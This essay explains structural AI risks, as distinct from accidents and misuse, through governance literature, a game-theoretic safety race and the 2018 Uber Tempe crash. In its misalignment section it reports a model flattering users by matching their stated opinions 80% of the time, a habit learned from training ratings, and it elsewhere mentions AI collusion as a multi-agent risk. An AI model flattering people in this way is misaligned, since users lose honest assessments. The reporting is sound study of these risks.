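# Structural Risks from AI and How They Differ from Accidents

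## Accidents, misuse and harms that nobody intends

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are risks of harm that arise from the incentives and circumstances in which many people make decisions, rather than from one person's malice or one machine's failure. The term comes from AI governance, the study of how societies make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well.

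The combustion engine worked as its builders intended, turning fuel into motion, and people put it into cars, tractors, tanks and aircraft. Over the following century, cities sprawled because commuters could live far from their work, air forces learned to bomb cities hundreds of miles behind the front, and engine exhaust helped to warm the climate. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, cites these as cases where it is hard to name any person or group whose negligence or ill will explains what happened. The family that moved to the suburbs did nothing wrong, and neither did the engineer who made engines more efficient. Bombing fits less well, since people who drop bombs do mean harm. But a state whose rival had bombers had a reason to build its own, even if it would have preferred not to, and no single engineer or general could have removed that reason by behaving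 better.

Most early writing on the dangers of AI started somewhere else, with the question of who or what had failed.

### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its developers or users did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an accident as a case where a designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. One example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something.

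Amodei and his co-authors sort accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. First, the designer may specify the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly will knock over a vase in its way, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision. Second, the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is meeting it. The robot should throw out stray sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody wants to answer a question about every object on the floor. Third, the robot may have the right objective but learn poorly. It may experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or clean an office with the harsh chemicals that worked in a factory.

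This is an engineer's classification, and every entry identifies something an engineer could fix. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the problems with real deployments to look for the parts of each case that such a scheme does not adequately cover.

Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people who use an AI system for harmful ends. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the standard early treatment, grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It covers only cases in which a person or organisation deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. In a familiar example, a telephone scammer uses AI to imitate the voice of the victim's daughter, and the software works perfectly. Other cases are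 harder to classify, because Brundage and colleagues count an outcome as harmful from the victim's point of view, and they note that the same surveillance tool can catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), gives a somewhat stricter definition, under which a system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. "Knowingly" here requires only that the reason for the harm lies inside the system or its training, where the system could in principle have predicted it. If a chatbot tells a joke to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the reason lies outside the system, and the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment. Flattery can count as misalignment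 because its cause can lie in the training. The paper cites an experiment in which users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's verdict matched the user's opinion 80% of the time. One likely reason is that the people who rated answers during training gave better marks to answers that agreed with them, which taught the model to please.

This flattery is an accident under the 2016 definition, because the designers wanted an honest assessment and got something else. More recent writers tend to separate misalignment from accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) keeps the word "accident" for harms that occur without anyone, human or machine, realising the consequences. The distinction helps developers choose safeguards. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to work about as well against a machine's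 honest mistakes as against human ones, but they want developers to treat a possibly misaligned system as a company would treat an untrusted insider. The older, wider sense of "accident" is more useful for the contrast with structural risk, since it covers every case where the system did something its makers did not want.

By the end of the 2010s, people usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called this division a prevailing approach in the field in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the article that introduced the structural view. The division was attractive because, for each kind of harm, one could identify somebody who could have prevented it, and so list things to do.

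People worried about misuse wanted to keep dangerous capabilities away from those with bad motives and, as a last resort, to deter misuse by punishing culprits. Brundage and colleagues recommended that researchers consider harmful applications before choosing and publishing work, and hire "red teams", specialists who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before attackers do. They also raised the possibility of offering a capability as a paid service without sharing the technical details. They wanted lawmakers to work closely with technical experts, and perhaps to revise the legal definition of hacking to cover attacks that feed an AI system false data.

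The remedy for accident risk was better engineering. Developers were to make systems interpretable, meaning people can see roughly why an algorithm behaves as it does, and robust, meaning an error or an unfamiliar situation does not lead to catastrophe. Lawmakers could use product liability and safety regulation, as they already did for cars and medicines.

Aligning an AI system does not prevent its misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think that in principle some techniques need not. Intuitively, a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user who wants to kill people.

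Both founding papers also acknowledge harms that they do not cover. Amodei and colleagues list the economic and social consequences of AI under "policy", as a related topic for others to address. Brundage and colleagues explicitly exclude threats that might follow from mass unemployment, as well as dangers that come from the interaction of people who mean no harm, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, or a conflict that runs out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster. They nonetheless call these threats "real, important, and urgent". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has since given such harms their own heading, "systemic risks", which covers the labour market and human autonomy, alongside its chapters on malicious use and malfunctions.

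A race to the bottom among people who mean no harm sounds paradoxical. Economists have two concepts that make sense of it.

### Externalities and collective action problems

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. If the brakes fail, the car may hit a pedestrian, who did not buy it and had no say in how thoroughly the company tested it.

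Companies tend to spend too little on preventing costs that fall on outsiders. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra round of testing costs a developer 10, spares the developer and its customers expected losses of 4, and spares everybody else losses of 20. Society gains 14 from the test. But the developer loses 6, even if it bears all of its customers' losses, so it skips the test out of neither malice nor incompetence.

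Competition is harmless, by the same calculation, if all the losses from a bad product fall on its buyers and they can see the danger, because they will then pay more for a safer one. Courts and regulators can handle much of the rest by making the company pay for the harm it does to outsiders. Askell and her co-authors think that all of these corrections work less well for AI than for most products. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and regulators struggle to measure it. Many of the victims are also outsiders. Biased software for deciding whom to hold before trial, for example, does more damage to the accused than to the authority that bought it. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are spread so thinly over so many people and come from so many companies that a court could hardly assign them to one. A large enough disaster could also cost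 more than any company or insurer can pay, which makes the threat of liability less effective.

A collective action problem, unlike an externality, requires at least two decision-makers. It arises when each actor's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. For example, two AI developers, A and B, are working on similar systems. Each can be careful, which means spending an acceptable amount of time and money on safety, or fast, which means spending less to get to market sooner. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff, and higher numbers are better.

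| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both are careful, they compete on equal terms with sound products. If only one is fast, it takes most of the market and leaves the other with little. If both are fast, they still compete on equal terms, but each is now responsible for a riskier product, so each gets 2 (bottom-right cell) instead of 3 (top-left cell).

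If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 4 from speed. If B is fast, A gets 1 from care and 2 from speed. Speed is better for A by one point either way, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both go fast and each gets 2. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing its choice alone, since switching to care would lower its payoff from 2 to 1. Both would prefer the outcome in which each is careful and gets 3, but it doesn't last because each could get 4 by switching to speed.

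Trust would not solve this. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Care is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A, and speed is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Speed is worth one point more whatever the value of *p*, so A would do better by going fast even if it were certain that B would be careful.

Changing the payoffs does help. If a court or regulator imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any developer that goes fast, speed yields 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, while care still yields 3 and 1. Care is then the better choice in both cases, so both developers get the 3 they wanted. With these numbers, any penalty above 1 would work.

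The problem may also be milder than the table suggests. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first is not always an advantage, because latecomers can build on the leader's research and wait until the law is clearer. Suppose, then, that a developer who goes fast alone gets only 2.5 instead of 4. Each developer now does best by matching the other, so there is a good equilibrium in which both are careful and a bad one in which both are fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A should be careful if it believes the probability that B will be careful is above two thirds, so trust, which made no difference in the original table, now decides the outcome. This version still fits Askell and colleagues' broad definition of a collective action problem, which requires only that each party expects to do better by defecting, given what it thinks the others will do. They add that repeated interaction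 makes cooperation easier, because a company that cuts corners today can expect its rivals to respond tomorrow. A single-round table is therefore too pessimistic. It also omits the many degrees of care that real companies choose among, and some companies may spend too little on safety without ever having decided to.

The table includes only the two companies, and the two concepts overlap in the harm to everyone else. A price war is also a collective action problem, but it is mostly good for the public because the sellers' loss is their customers' gain. A race on safety is worse because it also harms people who are neither sellers nor customers. The developers have a reason to get from 2 to 3, and might pay something for a rule that achieved this. They have much less reason to spend money on preventing harms that fall entirely on others, so even two developers who cooperate perfectly may take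 less care than the public would choose.

Neither developer in this story wants to harm anyone, and both understand their own products. If a system that one of them rushed to market fails, that will still look like an accident. To rule out accidents as well, we can ask what AI risks would remain if every system behaved as its developers intended and every user meant well.

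## What "structural risk" means

Railways may have contributed to millions of deaths in the First World War, even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use them to illustrate structural risk. Armies in 1914 travelled to the front by train, and the European powers' railway schedules interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A minister who only wanted to look firm could not easily send half an army, and one who preferred to wait had to worry that the other side's trains were already moving. On one prominent account, this helped turn a crisis into a general war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians and political scientists still argue about how much the railways mattered, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point requires only that such schedules could have had this effect.

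### Looking past the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that people who think in terms of accidents and misuse tend to look only at the proximate cause of a harm, the last act or failure before it. That leads them to aim their remedies at the system that behaved in unintended ways or the person who misused it. The causal chain is often much longer, so there are often more places to intervene.

Catalogues of AI risk can have the same bias, because it is hard to say who caused a harm that has thousands of contributors. *The AI risk repository* (2024) collected 1,725 risks from earlier documents and sorted 1,480 of them by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it arose. It discarded "damage to political and economic institutions" as too broad to code. This is weak evidence of bias, since it discarded only 87 entries, about 5%, and some of those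 did not describe a risk at all.

Social scientists distinguish "structure", the environment and incentives that everyone in a situation faces, from "agency", the choices individuals make. In an avalanche, the steepness of the slope is structure, and the choices of the skier who sets it off are agency. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which skier set off the avalanche. Someone worried about misuse imagines a malicious user with different motives or no access to the technology, and someone worried about accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, changing what one agent does makes harm much less likely. The structural perspective assumes that, in many situations, the level of risk would stay basically the same even if one agent behaved differently.

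This criterion is looser than it looks. "In many situations" makes it a working assumption rather than a definition, and "basically" doesn't specify how much the risk may change. Suppose fifty skiers cross a slope and each independently has a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If one skier stays home, it is 1 − 0.9⁴⁹, or 99.4%. If the slope is gentler, so that each of the fifty has only a 1% chance, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. But with only two skiers on the steep slope, the risk is 19%, and persuading one to stay home cuts it to 10%.

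So the criterion works best for harms that many people could each cause. It also works where someone else would step in for anyone who held back, as when a rival takes the market a cautious company gives up. It works less well for a contest between two parties, where one of them can make a large difference.

### Two directions of influence

AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest checking, among other things, whether a new technology makes defensive moves look offensive, adds to uncertainty, creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or makes a competition look winner-take-all. Many analysts worry, for example, that AI will help attackers more than defenders in cyberspace. A state that believes this has a stronger reason to break into its rivals' networks early, even if it only wants to protect itself. A similar worry applies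 to nuclear deterrence, where AI could make a war more likely even if the war itself were fought without AI.

The economic examples are less dramatic. AI may bring increasing returns to scale, where a company gets more out of each extra unit of input as it grows, which favours companies that are already big. It may also make machines more attractive than workers, and personal data easier to collect and sell. None of this requires a malfunction or malicious intent, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that outcomes such as the erosion of privacy can also be caused maliciously.

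Structure also affects AI, because incentives influence how people build and use AI systems, including systems whose failures look like ordinary accidents. The engineers who switched off the emergency brake on an Uber test car before its fatal crash in 2018 were under pressure from inside and outside the company. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. If he was right, the safety of American weapons depends partly on what other governments decide.

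These two directions call for different kinds of investigation. When AI changes structure, the AI system may be so far removed from the harm that an investigator who starts from the harm never finds it. When structure changes AI, the system is directly involved, and the investigator may stop there without examining the structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore want the engineers and ethicists who already work on AI policy to be joined by social scientists and historians, many of whom study how bad outcomes can happen without anyone wanting them.

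In a later discussion of the combustion engine, Dafoe points out that it is hard to find a moment shortly before the harm from urban sprawl or climate change when somebody could have stepped in. With a dangerous product, someone could at least have cancelled the launch the day before.

### A perspective or a category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside accident and misuse. Other writers made it a third category of risk. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, puts accident, misuse and structural risks at the top level of a typology of catastrophic risks from AI.

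If structural risk is a category, we can ask how much of the danger from AI belongs in it. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, puts the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) in this category. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that such proportions make no sense if structure is a perspective, because we can examine any risk from that perspective. They prefer to ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce it compared with other interventions.

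They use "structural causes" to mean incentives that make people more likely to take harmful actions, even when those people are competent and well-intentioned. This definition is a bit narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. It leaves out, for example, the danger created when a government misreads its rival's intentions, because a misreading is not an incentive, even though new technology may have made it more likely.

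Clarke and Whittlestone then divide the risks into two groups, one for each direction of influence. They call one group "AI risks with structural causes". For example, researchers may publish a language model because it helps their reputation, and someone else may use it to produce misinformation on a large scale. This is partly misuse. In another example, companies and armies hand over more and more control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind. Everybody involved may be competent and mean well, so this is neither misuse nor an accident.

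The other group is "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", where the proximate cause need not involve AI. For instance, AI might speed up biotechnology, and a terrorist might then get hold of a dangerous technique that would otherwise have taken decades to develop. AI might also make surveillance more profitable, so that people lose their privacy even if no one means them harm. Both groups therefore include some cases that involve misuse and some that do not.

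Clarke and Whittlestone accept that someone could still define structural risks as those where structural causes are especially important, as long as they admit that the category has vague borders. Clarke later became more sceptical of even this definition, writing in a comment under the piece that malice, incompetence and incentives can all make things go wrong, often in a complicated mixture, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a risk to be "mostly" one of them.

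### Two definitions from Google DeepMind

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, returned to sorting risks into categories. Their four areas, misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, correspond to different kinds of remedy. They warn that these areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They leave structural risks out of the scope of their technical work, but still describe them in two ways.

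The paper's summary defines structural risks as harms from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent the harm. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 criterion, but theirs is whether the *level of risk* would change, rather than whether the *harm* would have happened. For example, a skier who set off an avalanche could have prevented it by staying at home, but the slope would have been almost as dangerous for everyone else.

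In the body of the paper, structural risks are harms that no human or AI intends, and whose cause lasts long enough that people could in principle have counteracted it. The lack of intent separates them from misuse and misalignment, and the length of the cause separates them from mistakes. For Shah and colleagues, a mistake involves a sequence of outputs short enough that society around the system stays roughly the same while the system produces them. A harm can meet the time requirement and still be sudden, as when a dam bursts after twenty years of neglect.

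A risk can fit one definition and not the other. The body of the paper gives the example of AI companions that distract people from more genuine relationships. This harm can take years and nobody need intend it, so it fits the definition given there. It fits the other definition less well, because a lonely person with a chatbot is not much of a multi-agent dynamic, and the company that made the chatbot might prevent much of the harm by designing it differently. The paper also lists the possibility that AI systems are conscious, which raises questions about how people ought to treat them and does not fit either definition very well.

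### Classifying the forces

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024, revised 2025) focuses more on the forces behind harms than on sorting the harms themselves. It defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within society, including feedback loops, incentives and imbalances of power.

He divides them by what comes first. Under "antecedent structural causes", existing social arrangements make an AI hazard more likely. One of his examples is software developers' habit of publishing openly, which has been very useful for science but could also spread an unsafe model before anyone understands it. Under "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first and changes society, as when it gives a small group abilities that used to require a state. A third category, "deleterious feedback loops", covers cases where AI and social arrangements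 influence each other.

Kilian's main example of a loop is a race to build AI. Companies speed up their releases and may cut corners on safety to stay ahead of each other. Governments see a question of national security and invest more, which gives the companies another reason to hurry. A rival state responds with its own programme. Kilian describes American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China as part of this loop, since they grew out of distrust and encouraged both a black market and faster development of Chinese chips. It is not always possible to say which step came first, and Kilian calls the classification something of a chicken-and-egg problem.

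He identifies trust, power and incentives as the forces behind structural risk, and traces them at different levels, from individuals and companies to states and the world. For example, two states that distrust each other may both put untested AI into their defence systems, which gives each more reason to distrust the other. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, similarly thinks researchers pay too little attention to the chain of events that leads a society to depend on an AI system, compared with what might happen once it does.

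Kilian's scheme rules out so little that it is not much help in deciding which risks are structural. He counts the use of AI to design a biological weapon as a risk with an antecedent AI system cause, although most people would call it misuse. He also says that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and that it may be clearer to treat structure as a perspective. His classification can still help someone look for places to intervene in a causal chain.

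### "Systemic risk" and other neighbours

Many writers use "systemic risk" for something close to structural risk, but the phrase already had an established meaning in finance, where it means the risk that trouble at one institution, or in one market, spreads until the whole financial system stops working. For example, a bank fails and cannot pay its debts to other banks, some of which then cannot pay theirs. The emphasis is on the spread, and the original trouble can be anything, including fraud or a software fault. A structural risk from AI need not spread in this way. If every employer separately finds it cheaper to monitor its staff, people lose privacy even though no employer's failure has caused another's.

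The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses "systemic risk" as a legal term for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most capable general-purpose models. These risks must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it gives developers of these models extra duties, such as testing them for dangers and reporting serious incidents. A terrorist's use of one of these models to help make a chemical weapon can be a systemic risk under the Act, even though it is misuse, while a harm that builds up from thousands of smaller models might not be one.

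The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the heading "systemic risks" for risks to the labour market and human autonomy. These are much closer to structural risk, but the heading groups harms by where they appear, in society at large, rather than by their causes. An arms race between states may have structural causes, but it would not fit under this heading because it is neither a labour market problem nor one of personal autonomy.

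*The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "systemic" for threats that emerge as AI becomes part of complex social systems and that no single actor intended, which is roughly what others call structural risks. But it classes races between developers, the most familiar example of a structural problem, as "risk amplifiers" rather than systemic risks. Accidents and coordination failures are also on this list, because they too make every other kind of risk more likely. These amplifiers are risk factors, conditions that make a harm more likely without being the harm itself.

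"Multi-agent risk" is a newer term, in which "agent" usually means an AI system that acts with some independence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses it for risks that come from the incentives of interacting agents or from the way a system of agents fits together, such as conflict, collusion and failures that cascade from one agent to the next. One anonymous expert thought these were more a catalyst for other risks than a separate risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly treats the number of agents as one dimension along which any risk can vary. Multi-agent risk overlaps with structural risk because it includes harms that cannot be traced to a single agent. But the structural risks of 1914 involved no artificial agents, and some structural risks from AI need not involve several.

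### Five cases

The definitions are easier to compare on particular cases:

- Two hostile states have automated their warning systems and part of their response. Both systems work as specified, but a false alarm starts a series of countermoves that ends in nuclear launches within minutes.
- Several states spend years building AI weapons because their rivals are doing the same.
- People gradually stop trusting what they read online, because AI has filled the internet with text of uncertain origin. Some of it is propaganda and much of it is harmless.
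- A company uses AI to become so efficient that its competitors go out of business.
- A self-driving car kills a pedestrian after engineers, worried about looking worse than competitors, switch off its emergency brake.

Some entries in the table come from the writers' own examples. The others are based on their definitions, and reasonable people could fill in a few of them differently.

| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Clarke and Whittlestone | Shah and colleagues | Kilian |
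|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast nuclear escalation | Structural | AI risk with structural causes | A mistake, if the cause starts with the alarm; structural, if it starts with the decision to automate | AI system cause, with a feedback loop |
| Arms race | Structural | Either group, depending on the eventual harm | Structural, unless a state attacks on purpose | Feedback loop |
| Falling trust online | Structural, though some contributors commit misuse | Non-AI risk partly caused by AI | Structural, but propaganda alone is misuse | AI system cause |
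| Monopoly | Structural | Non-AI risk partly caused by AI | Structural, if no one intends the harm | Feedback loop that concentrates power |
| Car crash | Accident with structural causes | AI risk with structural causes, and partly an accident | Probably not structural | Structural cause behind an accident |

How to classify the nuclear case depends partly on whether a structural cause must be slow. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set no minimum duration, so a ten-minute war can be as structural as a ten-year one, provided that the states were under pressure to automate. Shah and colleagues do require a slow cause, although the definition in their summary doesn't mention time. If the cause is the exchange between the two systems, there was no time to counteract it, and the case looks like a mistake. Shah and colleagues name military applications as one of the two settings where a mistake could most plausibly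 do severe harm, because competitive pressure might lead states to deploy AI despite the risks. But that pressure would have built up over years. If we count from when the two governments decided to automate, there was plenty of time to counteract the pressure, and the same war is structural.

I would start with the decision to automate if the aim is to prevent such wars, and with the alarm if the aim is to design a system that can stop one.

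The case also shows the weakness of the 2019 criterion, because only two states are involved. If one of them put a slow and sceptical human back in charge, that might break the chain of countermoves and change the level of risk. The criterion works better for smaller agents, such as a single general. A state might replace a general who objected to automation with one who did not, and the danger would remain.

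Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether falling trust and the monopoly count as structural risks depends on intent. They list misinformation among their examples of structural problems, even though propagandists intend harm. The example fits if the harm in question is the general loss of trust. Someone who spreads lies about a candidate wants that candidate to lose, but probably doesn't want people to stop trusting what they read. That loss of trust is an unintended by-product, and it would continue if any one propagandist stopped. The monopoly is harder to classify, because the company does want to be rid of its competitors and may know that customers will pay more afterwards. Whether it intends that harm depends on whether a foreseen side effect counts as intended, which the definition doesn't settle. Zwetsloot and Dafoe can avoid the question, because if AI favours big companies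 strongly enough, another company would have taken the market had this one held back.

The car example shows why the difference between a harm and a level of risk matters. Leaving the brake enabled would probably have saved the pedestrian, and the brake is one system's safety control, so the crash does not count as structural under the test in the DeepMind summary. But if every company's engineers are under the same pressure, one careful team does little to change how many people such cars will kill.

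## How structural risks differ from accidents

When anxious engineers have contributed to a car crash, it is hard to separate the structural risk from the accident. Two invented cases that differ more clearly are an easier place to start.

An example of an accident is a hospital's tumour-detection software missing a tumour after its developers trained it on images from another make of scanner. An example of a structural risk is job seekers writing their applications with AI. Each of them can now send two hundred applications instead of twenty, so employers buy AI to sort them. The number of jobs hasn't grown, so applicants as a group gain nothing, and employers learn less from a well-written letter than they used to.

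At the hospital, one part of the system did not do what people wanted. In the job market, every part works. The letters are good and the sorting is quick, but everybody having these tools at once causes trouble.

The developers could have prevented the missed tumour by testing their software on the hospital's own scanner. But a job applicant who goes back to writing twenty letters by hand does not prevent the harm from AI-written applications, and is less likely to get a job.

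The two harms also take different amounts of time, though accidents and structural harms don't always differ in this way. The software missed the tumour on a particular day, while application letters gradually stopped being informative. But the cause of the accident may go back years, to when the developers chose their training images, and a structural harm can happen in minutes, as it would if two automated warning systems started a nuclear war.

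Better training images would solve the hospital's problem, but a better letter-writing program would make the job seekers' problem worse. Engineers can still help reduce structural harms. They developed catalytic converters, which remove most of the carbon monoxide from a car's exhaust, but American carmakers fitted them widely only in the mid-1970s, after Congress had set emission limits that were hard to meet without them.

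The patient can also sue the hospital or the developers, but a graduate who sends two hundred application letters and gets no interview has nobody to sue, because no applicant or employer did anything wrong.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had installed its own driving system in the car and employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. The most thorough account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

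The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber's software classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to expect them. The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

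The car was designed not to brake for the next second. The engineers worried that false alarms would make it brake violently for no reason, so they had built in a pause for the software to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. The car didn't warn the operator when the pause began. The engineers had also capped how hard the software could brake, and had set it not to use even that much force if doing so would only soften a collision rather than prevent it. When the pause ended, the car sounded an alarm and prepared to slow down gently, but it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

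Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians, but this brake switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave the NTSB technical reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the car's brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

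The operator might also have prevented the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

### Two readings of the crash

Someone who treats the crash as an accident looks for the parts that failed and repairs them. Uber did much of this before it returned to public roads nine months later. Its engineers changed the radar's frequency, worked out with Volvo which brake command should take priority, removed the one-second pause, and programmed the software to expect people to cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and prevented the crash. The company also put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert a supervisor when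 the driver looks away for several seconds. There had been real technical obstacles to leaving Volvo's brake on, but the engineers removed them quickly, which suggests that Uber's priorities had also kept it off.

Someone who reads the crash structurally asks why one distracted person was the last defence. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and that its head of operations doubled as safety manager without any experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Psychologists have found that people are very poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and become more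 complacent as the system improves. A replacement operator would have had the same tedious task.

The causes extend beyond the company. Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car, and in November 2019 another company could still have tested there as Uber had. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, invited developers to submit safety reports but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that the regulator require and evaluate these reports, and that Arizona have experts review a company's safety plan before allowing tests.

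Rules like these change every developer's incentives at once, though not always for the better. California makes companies report how often their self-driving software hands control to a human or a human takes over. Critics have objected that a company can improve its figures by letting the software carry on when it should stop.

Reporters also found pressure from above. Employees told Business Insider that the unit had turned off emergency braking partly to impress Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April 2018, and documents seen by the outlet supported their account. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber said it wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Both explanations can be true, because unnecessary braking would have made the ride less impressive.

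Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their account of the crash in February 2019, nine months before the NTSB adopted its final report. They wrote that the car detected Herzberg early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. This is probably true of Volvo's brake, but it is not true of Uber's, because by the time the software registered an emergency, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than the engineers allowed. The NTSB's preliminary findings, as MIT Technology Review noted, had not addressed whether braking at that point would have been enough.

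Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wrote that the engineers wanted to impress the chief executive and were afraid of looking bad next to competitors. Business Insider's sources support the first motive, but there is less support for the second. The NTSB attributed the decision to disable Volvo's brake to technical complexities and did not mention competitors in its explanation. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two safety drivers, so in one respect they were more careful than Uber. If the market had forced every company to save money by dropping the second driver, Cruise should have done so too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also left out the operator, whose failure to watch the road was the probable cause in the NTSB's judgement.

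Beyond the operator, the best-documented causes are therefore a badly organised company and a permissive state. Whether the company's habits count as structural depends on whose choices we are considering. An operator or a junior engineer had to work within those habits and could do little to change them. But Uber, as one developer among many, could have made its tests much safer without waiting for anyone else.

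### What accident researchers already knew

Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him describing the errors of both car and operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem". Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticized the accident perspective because it tends to stop at the last link, but Sumwalt, an accident investigator, also considered the actions and decisions that came before it.

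Accident researchers have been finding structural causes for decades, which makes it hard to draw a sharp line between accidents and structural risks.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however careful their operators are, because their parts affect each other in ways nobody expects and events follow each other too quickly for anyone to step in. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make such a system more dangerous by adding new ways for parts to interact. Uber had this problem with its car's two brakes, whose radars could interfere with each other. Its engineers responded by switching one brake off.

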